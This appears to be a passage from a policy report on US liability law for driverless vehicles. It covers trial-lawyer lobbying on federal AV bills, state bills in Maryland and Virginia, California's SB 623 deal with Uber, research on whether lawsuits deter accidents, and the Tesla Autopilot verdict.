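The strongest evidence that AAJ helped block a federal bill comes from 2018. Eno, which follows transport legislation but does not campaign on this issue, wrote that AV START was the victim of "a post hoc resistance campaign by the trial lawyer lobby" and later objections from other groups. Thune, who wanted the bill to pass, said AAJ's support was key to winning over Democrats.

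*American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, went further. It argued that AAJ seized on the bill as a consolation prize after losing *Epic Systems*, a Supreme Court case of May 2018 on arbitration clauses in employment contracts. The dates don't fit well, because the Center for Auto Safety and its allies had already asked for the arbitration ban in March, though AAJ may have pressed harder after the decision.

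The institute also called arbitration "at most a tangential issue". If so, the bill's sponsors could have conceded it without losing much. They took 14 months after the committee's vote to offer a version that AAJ would accept, so both they and AAJ were responsible for the delay.

Satisfying AAJ was probably necessary to pass the bill, but it was not enough. The week of December 3 is a rough test, because for a few days AAJ's main objections were settled and it had not yet turned against the whole draft. Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey told reporters that same week that they still had concerns, and Jan Schakowsky, a leading Democrat on the House bill, said the draft fell "woefully short" on passenger safety, privacy and other matters. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described a dispute that set some carmakers against safety advocates and states. Cyclists' and pedestrians' groups had objected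 that the original bill did not require tests of how well cars detect pedestrians and cyclists, and 27 groups had asked for more cybersecurity protection.

AAJ may have influenced some of these objectors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cathy Chase's AV START Act Flip-Flop* accused safety advocates of providing cover for the lawyers, noting that Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, praised the Senate bill in October 2017 and attacked it in August 2018. But Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe between those dates, which would be reason enough for a safety advocate to reconsider. Reason magazine's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan* also blamed the stall on safety fears, which it considered excessive.

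There is less evidence against AAJ for 2026, despite Carney's charge that July. The reported reasons for the close vote in February were preemption and data, the parties split almost evenly, and unions were openly opposed. AAJ's lobbying may have shaped Democrats' views on preemption, and because private lobbying leaves little public trace, AAJ could have had more influence than is publicly known. Even so, most of the delay since January seems to come from the parties' disagreement over how much power the states should keep.

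In May, members of the transportation committee were voting on five years of money for roads and transit in their districts, and the truck rules were a small part of it. The votes therefore don't show that trucks are less contentious than cars. Democrats on the committee were willing to accept the truck rules, though, which included concessions to labour and a firmer safety test.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

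Neither bill has become law. In July, Graves postponed the House vote on the highway bill until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). Congress then extended the existing transport programmes to December 11, 2026, by votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). The extension did not settle anything about automated vehicles.

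Democrats won the House in November, and all unfinished bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Larsen, the likely chair of the transportation committee, said its members would not be "starting from scratch". The truck provisions therefore have a good chance of returning. Campaigners want Larsen to drop the whole bill, mainly because it favours highways over transit. Davis (2026) noted in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that many of the members who wrote it will be gone.

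The prospects for the SELF DRIVE Act are weaker. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, said in February that the bill needed more time, and he would normally chair the committee under a Democratic majority. AAJ gives most of its political donations to Democrats, so it will probably have more influence over the next draft than it had over this one. Companies that want a national law for robotaxis may have to decide whether to keep fighting for arbitration clauses. Waymo has meanwhile grown under state rules. Firms such as Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have more to lose from waiting because their cars have no manual controls and they still depend on federal exemptions limited to 2,500 vehicles a year.

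## What liability rules do trial lawyers seek in the states?

Congress has not passed a national framework, so state law decides who pays when a driverless vehicle hurts someone. Trial lawyers mostly ask state legislatures to make a named company legally responsible for each vehicle and to preserve injured people's access to court. Companies and insurers mostly ask for limits on medical damages, evidence and lawyers' fees. No state appears to have capped damages specifically for automated vehicles, but some have general caps that would also apply to robotaxi crashes.

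### Four demands in Maryland

In 2026 Maryland legislators considered SB 909 and its House companion, HB 1295, which would have let driverless vehicles operate statewide. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), a company would have needed $1 million in insurance and a plan telling first responders how to deal with its vehicles, but no permit. Waymo, which hopes to open in Baltimore, supported the bills. A transit union and a railway union opposed SB 909 outright, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026).

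AAJ took a middle position. Its senior counsel for state affairs, Hinkle (2026), wrote in *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295* on behalf of Maryland's trial lawyers that "The objection is not to the deployment of automated vehicle technology". Hinkle made four demands.

The first was a named company with legal responsibility for each vehicle. The bills would have treated the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but software cannot be sued. Hinkle warned that the software developer, the vehicle manufacturer and the fleet operator could blame one another while the victim waited. This is a small problem with Waymo, which develops the software and runs the service itself, but it would be larger with trucks because Aurora plans to sell its driving system to carriers that run their own trucks.

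The second was a ban on forced arbitration, so that a passenger who clicked through an app's terms could still go to court. Hinkle exaggerated slightly in writing that the company selects the arbitrator, since companies usually name an arbitration service and both sides then have some say in choosing the arbitrator. But a court can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, so a legal mistake usually stands.

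The third demand was for a permit that the state could refuse. The bills would not have let the state make a company with a worrying record wait. Hinkle weakened this demand by adding that Maryland needed only a simple registration, in which the company named itself and certified its own system. Registration would not let the state turn a company away.

The last demand was for the power to suspend a whole fleet. The bills would have let the state suspend an unsafe vehicle's registration, which works for a problem in one car, such as worn brakes. But a software flaw is present in every car that runs the same version. Hinkle compared the bills' approach to impounding a reckless driver's car while letting the driver take another one the next day. Fleet-wide suspension is the strongest of the four demands because it follows from how the technology fails. California's DMV used such a power in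 October 2023, when it suspended the permits for all of Cruise's driverless cars.

Maryland's trial lawyers asked for more. In its *2026 Written Testimony* (2026), the Maryland Association for Justice called for $5 million in insurance and for companies to accept the authority of Maryland's courts before operating there. It also asked that any traffic violation by the automated system that hurts someone count as negligence per se, meaning the violation itself proves carelessness.

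Neither bill appears to have passed. The Maryland General Assembly's *Vehicle Laws* (2026) records no vote on HB 1295 after its March 5 hearing, and in May Virginia officials still listed Maryland as a state that allowed only testing.

### Virginia's SB 670 passed one chamber

Hinkle urged Maryland to copy Virginia's SB 670, writing first that the Virginia Senate had passed it and later that Virginia had "enacted" it. The Maryland association also called it law, but it had passed only the Senate. That vote was 35 to 4 on February 12, 2026, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Transportation Committee Agenda* (2026). On March 5, the day of Maryland's House hearing, the Virginia House committee postponed the bill to 2027 by voice vote, according to PRIA's *Fully autonomous vehicles; commercial use, civil penalty* (2026).

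The Senate's version, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 670* (2026), covers much of what AAJ wants. A company would need a state certificate to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the certificate holder would be "responsible for the safe operation" of each one. The Department of Motor Vehicles would have to approve the company's safety management plan and could suspend or revoke the certificate. The bill requires $1 million in insurance and bans forced arbitration with passengers and anyone else involved in a crash. It also bans clauses that make people sue in a court of the company's choosing. Companies would have to keep the vehicle's records of a crash, and courts would presume that the injured person's lawyer may see them.

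The enforcement power is weaker than Hinkle suggested. Before suspending a certificate, the department would have to send a notice and give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. California acted 22 days after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Under this process, Virginia might still have been waiting for the company's reply at that point. The process also starts with a finding that a particular vehicle is unsafe, which could lead to disputes over whether the department may act against the rest of the fleet.

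The department would also lack a basic measure of safety, crashes per mile. SB 670 would make companies forward the crash reports they send to NHTSA, but would not require them to report mileage. NHTSA does not collect mileage either, the state researcher Noah Goodall noted in Virginia's Autonomous Driving Workgroup's *April 24, 2026 Meeting* (2026). The department could fill this gap by regulation.

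The arbitration ban is the provision most likely to fail in court. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down a Virginia rule that kept car manufacturers from requiring arbitration with their dealers, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrode it, so the dealers needed Congress to protect them in 2002. In 2012 the Supreme Court overturned a West Virginia rule against arbitration clauses covering injuries in nursing homes. A robotaxi company could make the same argument against Virginia's ban. The ban would still discourage companies that did not want to fight the state that licenses them.

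SB 670 had support beyond the trial lawyers. Melvin (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Support of VA SB 670*, backed it on behalf of a free-market think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, which is some evidence that these liability rules are compatible with deployment. The bill stalled in the House over liability and the pace of the technology, according to the car dealers' newsletter, VADA's *2026 Capitol Briefs* (2026). Legislators did pass a separate bill ordering a study of job losses and gains, so labour got more from the session than the trial lawyers did.

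Trial lawyers attended the April meeting of a Virginia working group, which continued over the summer. The group's staff recommended that the DMV be able to deny, suspend or revoke permits, Cline (2026) reported in *Virginia moves toward regulating self-driving vehicles amid safety and liability concerns*. But they advised against creating new types of certificate, which SB 670 would do. Legislators told the group they wanted a comprehensive bill in 2027.

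### Who is at fault when nobody is driving

By May 2026, 27 states allowed driverless vehicles to operate beyond testing, according to the *May 22, 2026 Meeting* (2026) of Virginia's Autonomous Driving Workgroup. Most of them have no special rules on who pays for a crash. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that courts fall back on ordinary injury law, under which the vehicle's manufacturer, the supplier of its driving system and the company that assists it remotely might each be at fault.

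Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and injures a cyclist. If a human taxi driver had done it, a witness or a video would usually be enough to show carelessness. If the cyclist has to prove that the robotaxi's software was defective, the lawyer may need an engineer to study the code and show that a safer design was available. On a $150,000 claim, a cyclist who won would keep $40,000 after paying the lawyer's one-third fee and $60,000 for the expert. If running the red light were enough to prove the case and costs were only $5,000, the cyclist would keep $95,000, and the lawyer would risk far less by taking the case.

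This is why the Maryland lawyers asked for negligence per se. Their rule would be stricter for software than for human drivers, because Maryland courts ordinarily treat a person's traffic violation only as evidence of negligence. A company can therefore object that the rule is unfair. Supporters can reply that a company chooses in advance how its cars behave at a red light, while a person may just make a mistake.

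States define the driver of an automated vehicle differently. Texas used to treat the owner of the automated system as the operator. According to the Texas Legislature, SB 2807, the 2025 law that created the state authorisation, makes the system itself the operator, and any ticket goes to the owner or the authorised company. Yet the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *SB 2807 LE Handout*, written for police, defines the operator as whoever causes the system to engage. These definitions are clear enough for a traffic ticket but could cause trouble in an injury suit. The department can also restrict or revoke a company's authorisation, so AAJ's demand for a permit is already law in one of the states most welcoming to the industry.

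Tennessee's statute does not change product liability or judge-made law. It also treats a properly used automated system as the driver in deciding whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable, according to FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 55. Motor and Other Vehicles*. That protects someone who buys a self-driving car, but it could also help a fleet company that leases its cars and did not write the software. The injured person would then have to sue the manufacturer. A rule like SB 670's, which makes the certificate holder responsible, would close this gap.

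The choice between a negligence claim and a product claim also affects what a victim can recover. In Maryland and Virginia, an injured person who was even slightly careless usually recovers nothing in a negligence suit. In Maryland, that rule does not bar a strict product liability claim, in which the victim must prove a defect but not the defendant's carelessness. Georgia limits most punitive damages, which punish the defendant, to $250,000, but not in product cases. A lawyer for a badly injured client may therefore prefer a product claim despite its expense, while a client with a broken wrist needs the cheaper negligence claim. Trial lawyers want to keep both available.

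Insurance requirements vary as much as the fault rules. According to the Virginia group's April survey, Arizona and Georgia require only the same coverage as for ordinary cars, Florida requires $1 million for robotaxi services, and California requires at least $5 million. A high minimum matters little to Alphabet, which could easily pay a $5 million judgment. It protects people injured by a small company that might go bankrupt, but makes it harder for such companies to enter the market.

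### Which limits states have adopted or considered

A true cap sets a maximum sum. State caps on injury damages generally apply only to noneconomic damages, meaning compensation for pain, disfigurement and similar losses, not to medical bills or lost wages. Other liability limits reduce what people recover by shortening deadlines or controlling what juries hear.

| State | Limit | Where it applies |
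|---|---|---|
| Maryland | $980,000 cap on noneconomic damages, rising yearly | Injury suits generally |
| Tennessee | $750,000 cap on noneconomic damages, or $1 million for the gravest injuries | Injury suits generally |
| Iowa (2023) | $5 million cap on noneconomic damages | Commercial truck crashes, with exceptions |
| West Virginia (2024) | $5 million cap on noneconomic damages | Commercial vehicle crashes, with exceptions |
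| Florida (2023) | Two years to sue instead of four; nothing for people mostly at fault | Most negligence suits; the fault rule also covers product claims |
| Georgia (2025) | Limits on how lawyers present medical bills and suggest sums for pain | Injury suits generally |
| Texas (2021) | Trials in two stages, with some evidence about the company kept out of the first | Commercial vehicle crashes |
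| Utah (2026, as introduced) | Defence for manufacturers using state-of-the-art technology | Automated driving systems |

Maryland's cap would apply to a robotaxi crash under either SB 909 or a bill modelled on Virginia's, and neither Hinkle nor the Maryland association asked for an exception to it. The cap could matter more to a passenger paralysed in a crash than anything in SB 909.

The liability limits most specific to self-driving vehicles concern who can be sued and for what. Florida protects a car's original manufacturer when someone else converts the car to drive itself and the conversion causes the defect. Utah's SB 292, as introduced in 2026, went much further. It included the state-of-the-art defence and would have restricted the types of claim that people could bring against some developers and manufacturers, according to the Utah Legislature. Legislators passed a version in March,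 though it may not have kept those limits. The state-of-the-art defence has some logic, since a company can hardly be blamed for failing to use technology that did not exist. But if every company used the same inadequate sensor, each could argue that it met the state of the art.

Texas wrote its 2021 trucking law with human drivers in mind. If a carrier accepts responsibility for its driver's conduct, the injured person's lawyer usually can't tell the jury in the first stage of the trial that the carrier hired or trained that driver badly. When a truck has no driver, the carrier has no such conduct to accept responsibility for, so judges will have to decide how much of the law still applies. In 2025 Texas legislators considered a broader bill, SB 30, to restrict evidence of medical costs, but the two chambers did not agree on a final version.

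Florida bars people who are mostly at fault from recovering damages, which could matter a great deal in robotaxi cases. A pedestrian whom a jury finds 51% responsible gets nothing, while one found 50% responsible gets half. The best evidence will often come from the car's cameras and sensors, and the company controls the recordings, so injured people have a strong reason to want a disclosure rule like SB 670's. Disclosure could help the company just as much when the pedestrian was at fault.

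### Uber's campaign against lawyers' fees

Uber started the largest recent fight over injury law in California, and it wants less litigation whether or not its cars have drivers. In 2025 it won a law that cut the insurance ride-hailing companies must carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers. The requirement fell from $1 million to $60,000 per person, or $300,000 per crash, according to *Uber’s Ballot Initiative*, a blog post by DK Law, an injury firm that opposed the company. The law was part of a bargain in which Uber and Lyft accepted drivers' right to unionise, which SEIU wanted. Unions and trial lawyers are not always allies, since a union gained here from a deal that reduced what some injured passengers could recover.

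Uber then proposed a constitutional amendment for the November 2026 ballot. It would have capped lawyers' contingency fees at about 25% and limited what victims could recover for medical care in all of the state's car-crash cases, including those with no connection to Uber. Streetsblog California's *Uber’s Controversial Ballot Measure Seeks Caps on Lawyers Fees in Traffic Crashes* (2026) reported that the company had put an estimated $12 million into the measure by January. Uber had already tried to cap fees at 20% in Nevada, but the state supreme court blocked that measure in January 2025 because its description misled voters.

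The attraction for voters was obvious. An article reposted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog described a family whose case took four years and settled for $3.4 million, of which the lawyer received $1.2 million. A 25% fee would have been $850,000, leaving the family $350,000 more if a lawyer had still taken the case and got the same result. Nora Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who opposed the measure, said it had a "bumper sticker quality", according to CalMatters' *Uber ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors* (2026).

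A fee cap causes problems in cases that are less certain to succeed. In the earlier example, a claim with a 40% chance of winning $600,000 was worth an expected $44,000 to a lawyer charging one-third. That falls to $24,000 with a 25% fee and to $12,000 with Nevada's proposed 20% fee. Some clients with such claims would find no lawyer, and Uber would face fewer suits without having to show that any lacked merit. A cap only on large, easily won settlements would have avoided most of this problem.

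The Consumer Attorneys of California, the state's trial lawyers, responded with their own ballot measure. It would have given ride-hailing companies the same legal duties as taxis and buses and expanded their liability for sexual misconduct. The two sides spent more than $50 million on television advertising, according to a news report on the California Senate's website. They then negotiated a compromise, SB 623. Governor Newsom signed it on June 25, 2026, the last day to withdraw measures from the ballot, and both sides withdrew theirs.

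SB 623 contains no fee cap and applies only to ride-hailing crashes from January 1, 2027. It focuses on medical liens, under which a doctor treats an injured person and waits to be paid from the settlement. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.B. No. 623 Umberg & Papan. Automobile accidents* (2026), a plaintiff treated this way generally can't recover more than the 70th percentile of what providers in the area charge. If an investor bought a $50,000 medical bill for $15,000, no one could recover more than $15,000 for it. The bill bars lawyers from taking kickbacks for sending clients to such providers and from referring clients to clinics the lawyers own. It also requires Uber to check its drivers' criminal records every year.

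The lawyers kept their percentage and gave up part of what their clients could claim. Most of the loss should fall on doctors and the investors who buy their bills, because the law also cancels the part of a medical bill above the limit, so the deal may be less self-interested than it looks. Clients could still lose if doctors became less willing to treat people who can't pay in advance, or if juries awarded less for pain after seeing smaller medical bills. Lawyers would lose some fees too, because they take a share of a smaller total. Olson had warned that two organised groups can settle at the expense of people who aren't present. The Senate committee had heard of no opposition when it analysed the deal, five days after the public learned of it.

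SB 623 will probably not protect Waymo when people book rides directly with it. The law covers companies that connect passengers with drivers who use their own vehicles, and Waymo's cars have no drivers. Uber does connect passengers with such drivers, so it might claim the law's protection even when it sends a robotaxi. A court may have to decide whether the law applies in that case.

### The case for limits

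Trucking companies and their insurers argue that a few enormous verdicts raise costs for everyone. The American Transportation Research Institute, the industry's research organisation, studied verdicts above $1 million and found that the average rose from $2.3 million in 2010 to $22.3 million in 2018. The insurers' concern is real, but a few huge verdicts can easily distort an average. Nine verdicts of $2 million and one of $200 million average $21.8 million, although the typical verdict is $2 million. The institute's figures also left out smaller verdicts and the many cases that settle.

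The best-known example involved the trucking company Werner. In 2014 a pickup skidded on ice, crossed the median of a Texas interstate and hit a Werner truck, killing a boy and paralysing his sister. In 2018 a jury awarded the family nearly $90 million, partly because the truck was going too fast for the conditions. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the award in June 2025, finding that the truck's speed was not the legal cause of the crash. Companies can cite the seven years of uncertainty and the pressure such verdicts put on others to settle, while trial lawyers can answer that the courts corrected the result without a cap on damages.

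Manufacturers face the same risk. In 2024 a St. Louis jury ordered the trailer maker Wabash to pay $462 million over a crash in which a car went under the back of a trailer, killing two people. The judge later cut the total to about $120 million. A cap like Iowa's would have made little difference to the original verdict, because $450 million of it was punitive damages.

These cases matter to driverless companies because a jury could blame a crash on a design choice that exists in every vehicle in the fleet, and the first such verdict could encourage hundreds of other claims. An operator might also pay more per crash than the human drivers it replaced, even if it had far fewer crashes, because it has more money and keeps better records of what went wrong. Companies say this liability could delay vehicles that would save lives. Whether they are right depends partly on how manufacturers respond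 to the threat of lawsuits.

The direct cost of insurance is less alarming. Carriers paid about 10 cents a mile for it in 2023, out of total costs of roughly $2.27, so removing the driver would save about ten times as much as eliminating insurance. Liability is more likely to stop a small carrier after one bad crash than to determine whether a large company automates. Limits on punitive damages would address companies' fear of an unpredictable verdict more directly than a cap on compensation for pain, and would take less from the most badly injured people.

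## Does the threat of lawsuits make products safer?

Trial lawyers argue that lawsuits prevent injuries as well as compensate victims, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. Economists call this deterrence. The logic is sound, and one careful study of hospitals supports it. But most researchers who have looked for the effect have found little or none, and small-aircraft accidents fell after Congress took away the right to sue over older planes.

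### A barge and a braking fault

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. In his 1947 decision in the case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Under what is now called the Hand rule, an owner who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

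Suppose a $3 million change to a driverless truck's braking software would prevent 0.5 expected deaths over the life of the fleet. If the company would pay $10 million in damages for each death, the change would save it an expected $5 million in damages, more than the change costs. If a cap limits damages to $2 million per death, the change would save only $1 million, and a company that looks only at its own costs won't make it. The change is worthwhile for the public in both cases, because it costs $6 million per death prevented, less than half the $13 million value the Department of Transportation places on preventing a death.

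Damages can be too low even without a cap, because many injured people never sue. If only half of the families recovered the full $10 million, the company would expect to pay $2.5 million and would not make the $3 million change. Most state caps limit only noneconomic damages, so they are milder than the one in the example.

Accidents also depend on users, and liability can make users less careful, a response economists call moral hazard. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2008) presents a simple model in which the manufacturer pays a share s of accident losses and the user bears the rest. The manufacturer spends on safety until its last dollar prevents 1/s dollars of expected harm, and the user takes care until the last dollar's worth of effort prevents 1/(1 − s) dollars. If they split losses equally, each stops when a dollar prevents $2 of harm. If the manufacturer's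 share rises to 80%, it keeps spending until a dollar prevents only $1.25 of harm, but the user now stops at $5, so accidents may rise or fall.

### Small planes after 1994

Helland and Tabarrok used small aircraft to study users' response to changes in manufacturers' liability almost in isolation. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been making planes since around 1930, and injured people could sue them over a plane of any age. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred suits against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the plane, or the part at fault, was 18 years old. Lawsuits against manufacturers fell from about 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 a year by 2001.

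Manufacturers had settled a plane's design long before it turned 18, so losing the right to sue at that age could mainly change what owners and pilots did. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the law. A plane's annual chance of an accident was about 0.74%, and the law cut it by about 11%. They got almost the same figure when they used only the years after 1994 and looked at what happened as planes turned 18. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987. The final version of the paper, published in 2012, put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) on the blog Marginal Revolution.

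Owners who could no longer sue retired their planes sooner and flew less at night. In crashes that investigators blamed entirely on weather, pilots of planes past the limit for lawsuits were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had a recent inspection. These crashes are a useful comparison because a pilot's habits had little to do with who was in them.

It is less clear whether the law prevented deaths. In their 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok estimated about 58 fewer deaths a year, but they found a decline only in minor accidents, which made up 12% of the total. Pilots already have a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes. According to Tabarrok, the published version found that serious accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell.

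The study can't show whether lawsuits lead manufacturers to design safer planes. Helland and Tabarrok warned that moral hazard will not matter for many products because "consumers have few effective ways to control accidents". A robotaxi passenger with no controls is a clear example. The aviation result is more relevant to Level 2 cars, whose drivers can choose whether to watch the road.

Liability can also reduce safety by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that small-plane manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimated that this cut sales of new small planes by 90%, left pilots flying older ones and so raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. The recession of the early 1980s also hurt sales, so lawsuits probably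 caused less of the decline than they estimated. But if driverless cars are safer than the cars they replace, legal costs that raise their price could cause some crashes by keeping people in their old cars.

### Caps on malpractice damages

Hospitals are a better place to test whether lawsuits make the people who control a risk more careful, since patients can do little to prevent a surgeon's mistake. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped noneconomic damages in malpractice suits between 2003 and 2005. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps. An earlier version of the paper compared the five states with 26 that had not introduced caps in those years and put the increase at 10% to 15%. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise.

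Law professor Nora Engstrom, who later opposed Uber's proposed limit on lawyers' fees, reviewed that version in the online law journal Jotwell and found the result surprising. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, one in six valid claims receives no payment, and a doctor's insurance premium barely depends on that doctor's own record. Lawsuits therefore give doctors only a weak financial incentive to avoid injuries, so a cap on damages should change little. Zabinski and Black counted injuries from hospital billing records, which miss some, and acknowledged that something else might have changed in those states.

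Most other researchers have found no such effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between liability risk and the quality of care. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally do not harm patients, although a hospital association paid for the review. In one of the studies it covered, Frakes and Gruber looked at doctors on military bases, whom active-duty patients could not sue, and detected no effect of this immunity on the outcomes of births.

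These results don't rule out deterrence. As Courtemanche and Garuccio noted, a study may find no effect because it is too imprecise to detect one. Many of the older studies also counted deaths, and Zabinski and Black found no rise in deaths either.

The same review has a more useful finding for legislators, about joint and several liability. This rule lets an injured person collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, even one only slightly to blame. Where states limited it, birth outcomes were better in six results, unchanged in three and worse in none. One explanation is that doctors take more care when they can't leave a hospital to pay for their mistakes. If so, it matters a great deal whether the person who pays could have prevented the injury. This supports the demand by Maryland's trial lawyers for a named company responsible for each driverless vehicle, provided that company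 can change the software.

### Accidental deaths and car crashes

In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd compared accidental death rates across states from 1981 to 2000, excluding motor vehicle deaths, as states adopted various limits on lawsuits. Caps on noneconomic damages, a stricter standard of evidence for punitive damages and limits on product liability were associated with fewer deaths, while letting defendants subtract what a victim's own insurance had paid was associated with more. Overall, they associated the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Their explanation was that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, and that people who expect less compensation take more care.

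That total is about 1,200 deaths a year, or perhaps 2% of accidental deaths outside vehicles. Many of the deaths in that category are from falls and drug overdoses, and overdoses rose at different rates in different states for reasons unrelated to injury law. A small error in adjusting for those trends could produce much of the effect.

Evidence from road crashes is also mixed. From the 1970s, several American states, Quebec and New Zealand adopted no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim from an insurer and have less scope to sue a careless driver. Engstrom reported that some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths in Quebec and New Zealand, but others found no effect in the American states. Drivers risk being hurt or killed themselves and usually have insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit may give them little extra reason to take care. This may be less true of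 a software company, whose engineers aren't in the car.

| Study | What changed | Who could adjust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helland and Tabarrok | No suits over small planes older than 18 years | Almost entirely pilots and owners | 11% to 14% fewer accidents |
| Nelson and Drews | Manufacturers' liability costs rose | Buyers, who kept older planes | 25% to 35% higher accident rate |
| Zabinski and Black | Caps on noneconomic damages for malpractice | Mostly doctors and hospitals | 10% to 15% more injuries, no more deaths |
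| Rubin and Shepherd | Many kinds of limits on lawsuits | Companies, doctors and consumers | 24,000 fewer deaths outside vehicles |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different people's responses. When only users could change their behavior, a limit on lawsuits made them more careful. When the people who controlled the risk could change theirs, the best evidence that a limit causes harm comes from Zabinski and Black, but many other studies found no harm. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, called the evidence as a whole inconclusive. The trial lawyers' main claim about driverless vehicles is that manufacturers change new designs because they fear lawsuits, and none of these studies measured that.

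### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that liability is not worth its cost for many widely sold products. Customers avoid products known to be dangerous, and regulators set safety standards, so the threat of lawsuits may add little safety. They cited studies of small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines that had found little or no gain in safety from liability. Many victims also have insurance that covers some of their losses, and delivering a dollar to a victim takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. The injured cyclist in the earlier example, who had to prove a software defect, kept $40,000 of a $150,000 award, and the company had its own legal bill as well.

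In a reply, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) wrote that this evidence came nowhere near proving the claim, because a handful of studies that fail to detect deterrence in heavily regulated markets can't show that it is absent for most products. They also accused Polinsky and Shavell of leaving out other benefits of liability. Goldberg and Zipursky are known for the view that injury law lets people hold those who wronged them to account, which would be valuable even if it prevented no accidents. Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in a further reply.

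Polinsky and Shavell did accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. By that test, the case for it is fairly strong for driverless vehicles, because there is no federal standard for how well they drive. Market forces also protect passengers, who can choose another service, better than they protect pedestrians and other motorists. Shippers have little reason to ask how often a driverless truck forces other vehicles to brake if their freight arrives on time.

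Fear of the DMV probably does more than fear of a single lawsuit to make a robotaxi company careful in California. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its robotaxi dragged. General Motors, which had spent billions of dollars on Cruise, gave up on the robotaxis a little over a year after California suspended Cruise's permits. Fear of regulators would do less in a state that can't suspend a whole fleet.

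Liability may also discourage safer products because they are new. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argued that courts find it harder to judge innovative products than familiar ones, so a bias against novel risks could keep improvements off the market. A driverless car might crash far less often than human drivers and still occasionally make a mistake that no sober person would, and a jury would see only the mistake. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting the company show the jury the fleet's whole record.

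### The Tesla verdict

The $243 million verdict against Tesla in 2025 is the best-known test of how lawsuits affect automated driving, although it involved a Level 2 car, which the driver must supervise. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

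McGee settled with the victims separately. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reported that Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. The jury found that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jurors assigned Tesla one-third of the blame, which made it liable for about $43 million in compensation, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

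Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit still appears to be pending. In July a business coalition asked the court to throw out the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes the coalition's objection to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". According to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, SB 1616, died in committee in March.

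Economists judge whether such a sum is excessive by how often the company pays. If it pays for only a fraction of the harm it causes, damages should be the harm divided by that fraction, so that it bears the full cost on average. Tesla's total was 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be right if it paid in about 18% of such cases. The attorneys general's limit, a total of four times the compensation, would be right if Tesla paid in 25%. Nobody knows the true fraction, but Engstrom's figure of 2% for negligently injured patients suggests it can be low.

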